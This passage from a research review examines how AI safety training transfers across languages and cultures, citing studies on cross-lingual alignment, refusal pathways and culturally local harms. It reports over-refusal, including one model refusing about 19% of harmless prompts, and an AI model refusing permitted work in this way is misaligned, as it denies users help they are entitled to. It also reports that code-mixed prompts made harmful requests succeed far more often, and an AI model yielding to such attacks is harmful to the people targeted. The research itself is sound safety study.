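| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 23.8 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
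| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 8.1 |

Transfer was stronger between related languages. After safety training in Portuguese, 2.1% of answers in Spanish were harmful, compared with 23.7% in Slovak, and training in Slovak worked better in Czech than in Spanish. But training in English mattered more than training in a related language. English training reduced harmful answers in Slovak more than Czech training did, and in seven of the other 11 languages it worked better than training in the language itself.

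Safety training also transferred better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. After English training, 6.2% of answers in Latvian were still harmful, compared with 35.0% of answers in English after Latvian training. If harm were represented in exactly the same way in all languages, the direction of transfer should make little difference. The result fits a shared space centred on English better than a neutral one, although the Latvian training replies may also have been of lower quality.

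### Training languages to agree

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* that ordinary English safety training can do little for languages further from English. After they gave Qwen2.5 7B preference training on 2,835 English examples, its share of safe replies to 180 test prompts in Swahili rose from 6.1% to 7.2%, a difference of two prompts.

They then added a second goal, which was to make the model represent a prompt and its translations alike. For each English prompt, they had translations into nine other languages, but no translated replies. They took the hidden state at the end of each version, passed it through a learned linear map and rescaled the result to length 1. If all the vectors point in the same direction, the matrix that has them as its columns has only one singular value above zero. The extra term in the training therefore rewards the largest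 singular value, s₁, for dominating the others:

L = L_English + λ L_consistency, where L_consistency = −log [ e^(s₁/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T) ]

L_English is the usual loss on the English replies, and λ and T are settings that control the strength of the second goal. If the vectors for two languages have a cosine of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). When T is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.69 if c is 0 (the vectors are at right angles), 0.07 if c is 0.5, and 0.005 if c is 0.9. The consistency loss therefore mainly penalizes translations that the model represents very differently.

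The table shows the percentage of safe replies from Qwen2.5 7B.

| | Before training | English training | With consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

The method also reduced harmful answers in languages not used in its training. On MultiJail, the average rate across Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English training and to 0.5% with the consistency term.

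The Swahili starting point of 6.1% probably exaggerates the danger. On MultiJail, the same untrained model gave harmful answers to only 31% of Swahili prompts, and the scoring had a separate category for replies that made no sense. The paper gives an example of such a reply. When asked in Swahili which country it would bomb, the model named Kenya and then started discussing maize and cooking. The first test had no category for nonsense, so it may have counted many such replies as unsafe.

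MPO, a 2025 method, shows the same problem. It builds on the idea that preferences transfer, and trains the model to prefer good replies over bad ones by the same margin in every other language as in English. With Bu and colleagues' version, only 4.4% of Qwen's Swahili replies were safe on the first test, yet 0.3% were harmful on MultiJail.

With the consistency term, Qwen's average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7, although Gemma 2 9B's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. A stricter version, which pushed up the cosine similarity between every pair of translations, made 98% of Qwen's replies safe but cut its knowledge score to 45.9. Applying the term at the middle layers instead of the last layer preserved more knowledge but improved safety less.

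In low-resource languages, the model often replied in English, and some of its refusals were confused. When a Bengali prompt asked about sending anthrax by post, the model declined but also said the Bengali word for *gloves* might be a mistake. After training, it answered the Swahili question about bombing by saying there might be a mix-up in the language. These replies are safe, but they don't show that the model recognised the harm.

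The same doubt applies to another test. Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translations by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text, and 96.6% of the replies were still safe. They conclude that safety training tolerates noise, but a model that had learned to respond cautiously to anything in Swahili would tolerate noise too.

Even so, the experiment provides evidence on premises 3 and 5. English training changed little in Swahili until the researchers pushed the two languages' hidden states together. It then took effect in Swahili, although the model had no Swahili replies to learn from. Shared coordinates therefore seem to be enough for refusal to transfer, but Qwen's coordinates for Swahili and English were not similar enough to begin with.

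### Training where meaning dominates

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the representations that languages already share in a model's middle layers. To find the best layer, they grouped hidden states by language, and separately by meaning, with each question and its translations in one group. They computed a silhouette score for each grouping and picked the layer where the score for meaning exceeded the score for language by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In seven models, the chosen layer was always between 43% and 68% of the way through.

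They then trained a small detector to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the hidden states at that layer. When the detector classifies a request as harmful, the system inserts an instruction to refuse in the user's language, and they trained the model further to follow such instructions. All the training data was in English, Chinese and Korean. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of prompts, compared with ordinary preference training on the same three languages.

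| | Before training | Preference training | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, Swahili | 56 | 47 | 13 |
| MultiJail, Bengali | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| HarmBench, Swahili | 86 | 70 | 25 |
| HarmBench, Bengali | 52 | 33 | 16 |

Before training, the MultiJail figure for Swahili is 56% in *LASA* but 31% in Bu and colleagues' experiment on the same model. *LASA* scored replies only as "safe" or "unsafe", with no category for nonsense, which probably explains much of the difference. The language model that did the scoring was also least reliable in Swahili, where it agreed with people on 80% of the checked replies, compared with at least 95% in the other nine languages. LASA's lead over ordinary training is large enough that some errors of this kind would not eliminate it.

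The results depended on the detector's layer. With the detector at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate of harmful answers was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for the best ordinary method. At the chosen layer, it was 2.8%. This difference would be expected if the middle layers use similar coordinates for harm in different languages and the last layers mainly produce text in one of them.

Across the Qwen2.5 models, the detector's accuracy on Swahili prompts also rose with the model's Swahili score on a general-knowledge test, and levelled off in the strongest models. A curve with three adjustable numbers fitted this relationship almost perfectly (R² of .988), but a close fit is not very surprising with only about six models. The trend itself makes sense, because recognizing that a request is harmful requires understanding it.

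LASA is good evidence for premise 4, since a detector trained on three high-resource languages found harm in Swahili. It counts against premise 5 as a description of ordinary training, because Qwen already had usable information about harm in Swahili, but preference training in English, Chinese and Korean mostly failed to connect it to refusal. Yang and colleagues had to train that connection separately, and it was weaker when the harm was only implied. On requests partly in emoji, 3% of answers were still harmful after LASA when the meaning was plain, compared with 11% when the model had to infer it.

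### Shared pathways for refusal

If English training carries over, some of the same parts of the model should produce refusals in several languages. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for these parts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using English and nine other languages. For each language, they found the neurons that contributed most to refusals and excluded those that were also important in ordinary replies. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first altered the second. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway.

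Each language's pathway overlapped a little with the English one. To test whether the overlap mattered, the researchers set the shared neurons to their average activity on harmless requests. For comparison, they did the same to a random pathway of the same size. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail in non-English languages.

| | Unchanged | Random pathway disabled | Shared pathway disabled |
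|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |

Refusal in these languages therefore depends partly on components that English refusals also use, which supports premise 5. However, the researchers chose neurons by their contribution to the words of the refusal, so the shared components may do more to produce an apology than to recognise harm. A model could recognise harm separately in each language and still use the same components to refuse.

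Miao and colleagues then trained only the pathways, which contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, with English as the reference language. In Gemma, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, and the rate in Swahili from 14.6% to 2.9%. Ordinary preference training, which changes the whole model, lowered the average only to 11.5%. The better result from training so few parameters suggests that the model already has much of what it needs to refuse harmful requests in these languages.

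### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything. Bu et al. and Yang et al. ruled this out by checking that their models could still answer general-knowledge questions, but neither team tested whether the models refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in Korean and English, pairing every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Solar Open, a Korean model, had one of the lower harm scores, partly because it refused too much. It refused about 19% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model.

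LASA could have the same weakness. Its detector learned from a set of harmful requests and a set of general ones, and such sets are easy to tell apart. Balani and Panda's English classifier did much worse in Swahili when the harmless prompts used alarming words. A detector that makes similar mistakes would miss some harmful Swahili requests or block some innocent ones.

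## Whether the same conduct is right in every culture

Premise 6 of the argument for transfer is that people want the same conduct from a model in other languages as in English. Identical concept spaces would not settle this, because two people can have the same concept of blasphemy and still disagree about whether a model should help write a blasphemous joke.

A model can miss a harm because people express it in local terms, apply an English-speaking country's norm where another one holds, or change its moral judgement with the language when nothing relevant has changed. Making the model adapt more to local context can reduce the first two errors but worsen the third, and making it more consistent across languages can do the opposite.

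### Harms expressed in local terms

In France, chrysanthemums symbolize death, so a model that recommends them as a thank-you gift makes a mistake that no general list of dangerous topics would cover. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such problems without being asked. With native speakers' help, they chose 20 customs, taboos and legal risks in each of ten countries and hid each one in five everyday requests. In a Turkish example, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

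Ten leading models recognised the sensitive point 83.2% of the time on average when it was the whole of a short request, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer one. So in many cases the models knew about the custom but didn't apply that knowledge. They recognised 69.5% of the problems hidden in longer requests for the United States, compared with 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. Models built for particular countries mostly scored below 15%, so training on a country's language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its customs.

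Many of these mistakes would only make the user look rude. But the test also covers laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch, and a user who isn't warned about them could be prosecuted.

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe more serious cases from the Global South, drawing largely on their own earlier studies. One of those studies tested small and medium-sized models on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption across 11 cultures. Some replies passed standard tests for toxic language, but local annotators judged them insensitive or harmful. Typical faults were dismissive descriptions of local customs and one-sided accounts of political disputes. Further training on the annotators' preferences substantially reduced these faults and often improved the answers in other respects.

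Translating the user's words into English would not solve the problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or harmful, on culturally specific examples from South-East Asia written in English. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many harmful texts it finds with how often its warnings are right, was 16.9 out of 100 on Burmese examples and more than 40 on examples from the other cultures. Since the classifier could process English, it evidently lacked the cultural background needed to judge the Burmese examples.

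### Norms from the wrong country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, mention a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated tax advice that applied United States rules to Canadian taxpayers. To see how often models make this kind of mistake, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models in English and Mandarin, and an annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed.

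When told to give a single answer, the models assumed United States rules in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their replies to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern, wherever their developers were based. Without that instruction, they were less likely to assume one country's rules. The American models, for example, assumed United States rules in 29.2% of their English replies, and most of their other English replies compared several countries or answered in general terms.

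The mistake can happen in other languages too. A Chinese-speaking student in Canada could get China's rules, just as an English-speaking Canadian could get American ones. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is, or say at the start which country its answer covers. They acknowledge that too many questions would make the model tiresome to use.

Unwritten norms are harder to look up than tax rules. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average ratings. On average, their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did.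 The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at only .23 to .33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

The team then left out the name of the society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default ratings were less similar to Americans' own survey answers. When the team compared them with each society's actual answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

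### Verdicts that change with the language

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports how a model judged a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English and sided with them when it judged it in Chinese.

One could defend the change by arguing that a story in Chinese is more likely to be about a family in China, where people may have different expectations of parents. Li and colleagues tested this by separating the language of the story from the language in which the model wrote out its reasoning. If the story stays in English and only the reasoning switches to Chinese, the switch adds no information about the family.

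Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models judged them in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. The table gives the average change in the share of storytellers a model judged to be in the wrong.

| | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
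| Changing the language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

Some changes cancel out in these averages. Each model changed between 16% and 37% of its individual verdicts across the four combinations, counting only the set of dilemmas on which it was less stable. Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. The relative weight they gave to considerations such as care, loyalty and fairness hardly changed (an average rank correlation of .88). Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities with different severity, which should be easier to correct than a change of values.

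The experiment has two weaknesses. The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to role-play. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter. Even if these explain the result, it is still a problem for users, because the verdict depends on something that has no bearing on the parents' conduct.

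If these changes were cultural adaptation, models answering in Hindi should agree with Hindi speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models against native speakers' judgements in each of six languages. Agreement, measured by another version of F1 that runs from 0 to 1, was .75 in English, .63 in Spanish, .62 in Chinese, .57 in Russian, .47 in Arabic and .32 in Hindi. A model that gave the same verdict every time would score about .33 on an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions, so the low Hindi score may mean that some models failed at the task rather than disagreed with Hindi speakers. Either way, the results don't look like adaptation. The best of the models also gave similar written reasoning across languages, mostly weighing consequences in every language except Hindi.

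An older and larger comparison, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), asked 19 models in 107 languages whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, and compared their choices with about 40 million human answers. Few models matched people well overall, and the match was about as good in low-resource languages as in major ones.

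Political writing is similarly unstable. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A classifier trained to distinguish that model's supporting passages from its opposing ones then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two.

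Where the neutral passages fell depended much more on the language than on the model. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, nearly all of it in combination with the topic, and the model accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. However, 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts within a single language and topic. The study also used only one translation of each phrase. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral passages more than half as far as changing the language did (.163 compared with .284), so some of the language effect may come from word choice.

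Models' safety judgements also vary between languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found only 12.8% agreement across languages. If that figure counts only prompts with the same result in all 12 languages, it could be low even if models were fairly consistent. A model that gave its usual result 84% of the time in each language, independently, would give it in all 12 on only about 12% of prompts. But some models refused harmless requests, and others let unsafe replies through.

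### One language, many cultures

Researchers often use language as a stand-in for culture. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, treats a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. This is a reasonable shortcut for Danish but a poor one for Arabic, Spanish or English. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing countries that share a language, such as Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, and Great Britain, Kenya and the United States for English.

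Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a good test because people in both countries answered the everyday-norms survey with the same Arabic wording. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Across 16 societies, prompts in the local language made the models' estimates only modestly more accurate.

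Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, varied language and nationality separately. They gave a standard values survey to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, and told it to answer as various Saudis, as matching Americans, or as nobody in particular. They then calculated how much of the difference between the two countries' published scores the model's Saudi and American answers reproduced, using the same formula that Oppong and colleagues used for the retained harmfulness signal. The answers reproduced 87% of the difference in English and 62% in Arabic, so the model distinguished Saudis from Americans less well in Arabic. With no nationality given, its answers were much closer to the American profile in both languages, at .08 in English and .06 in Arabic on a scale from 0 (American) to 1 (Saudi), so using Arabic did not make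 the default more Saudi. The published scores are only a rough benchmark because they come from different years and different kinds of respondents.

One person may also use several languages, sometimes in one sentence. Banerjee and colleagues report that mixing languages raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 9% in plain English to about 69%. The same person, from the same culture, could make both kinds of request. A model that adjusts its standards to the language would have no sensible way to choose a standard for a sentence that is half Hindi and half English.

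### Global and local harms

If some harms are the same everywhere and others are local, safety training needs to cover both. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to separate them. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. A Spanish question about how many detergent capsules would be fatal is global, because people anywhere would recognise the danger. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not be educated is local, because to recognise the harm the reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out.

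Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local. The share was 49% in Filipino and 19% in Arabic. English-speaking countries have local harms too, and the share in English was 42%.

The team then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on global examples, local examples or both, and measured how often its answers were harmful:

| Safety examples used in training | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
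| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either kind of harm reduced the other, and local examples worked best for both. The true rates of harm were probably higher, because GPT-4 did the scoring and labeled fewer answers harmful than people did. In a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds, GPT-4 labeled 14.4% harmful, while native speakers labeled 30.5% harmful. In French, local harms increased despite the training.

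These results suggest that local and global harms have something in common that a model can learn. They don't show that communities agree about what is harmful, because each prompt's writer already considered it harmful.

### Whose standard should apply

Developers who accept that customs differ still have to decide whose judgement counts when people disagree about what a model should refuse. One option is a common core of rules for everyone, with local additions. This fits the distinction between global and local harms, and it lets developers add knowledge about chrysanthemums or the Badjao without reconsidering the rules on poisoning.

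Its main difficulty is that local rules can contradict the core as well as add to it. If a user asks for a satire of a king that could be illegal where the user lives, a warning adds to the core and leaves the choice with the user, but a refusal removes something the core may protect. Someone then has to decide what the core covers, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about the rules.

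A single standard for everyone avoids drawing that line. The best reason for it is that people should not lose protection because of where they were born or which language they speak. This matters most to minorities, since the local majority may be harming them. If most people around the Badjao thought it normal to keep them out of school, doing so would still violate a model's single standard against ethnic discrimination. A single standard also doesn't require identical behaviour everywhere. A model following the rule "don't let the user offend someone by accident" would recommend different flowers in different countries.

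But somebody has to write the standard, and the evidence on current models suggests it would be American. Most safety data is in English, and the models' default answers resemble how they portray the United States. Such a standard could present one country's compromises about speech, religion or family as universal.

Banerjee and colleagues favour giving local communities the power to define harm. People who live with a harm often understand it better than a distant developer does. For example, the local annotators caught faults that toxicity tests had missed. Communities also have a claim to decide because they bear the consequences.

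But the members of a community rarely all agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found wide disagreement within every country. A standard based on the average answer could entirely ignore a minority such as the Badjao. A government could also claim to speak for the community and define criticism of itself as harm. Jin and colleagues stress that their 40 million survey answers describe people's preferences and do not prescribe what a machine should do. Some of the questions offer a choice between saving an executive and saving a homeless person, and a majority for the executive would not make that choice right.

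Each position also gives consistency across languages a different meaning:

| | Common core with local additions | One standard | Community standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person asks the same question in Arabic and in English | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| People in two countries ask which flowers to give | Depends on local custom | Depends on local custom | Depends on local custom |
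| People in two countries ask how to poison someone | Same refusal | Same refusal | Same refusal if both communities forbid it |
| People in two countries ask for a satire of a religion | Same answer only if the core covers it | Same answer | May differ |

On all three views, the reversal in the paternity-test case is a fault if only the language has changed. Training a model to represent translations alike, as Bu and colleagues did, might reduce such faults, but it would also carry any mistake in the English standard into every other language.

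Community standards are the hardest to apply consistently because the model has to identify the user's community. The user's language is a poor guide, and asking is not always safe, since a dissident may have good reason not to tell a chatbot which country they are writing from.
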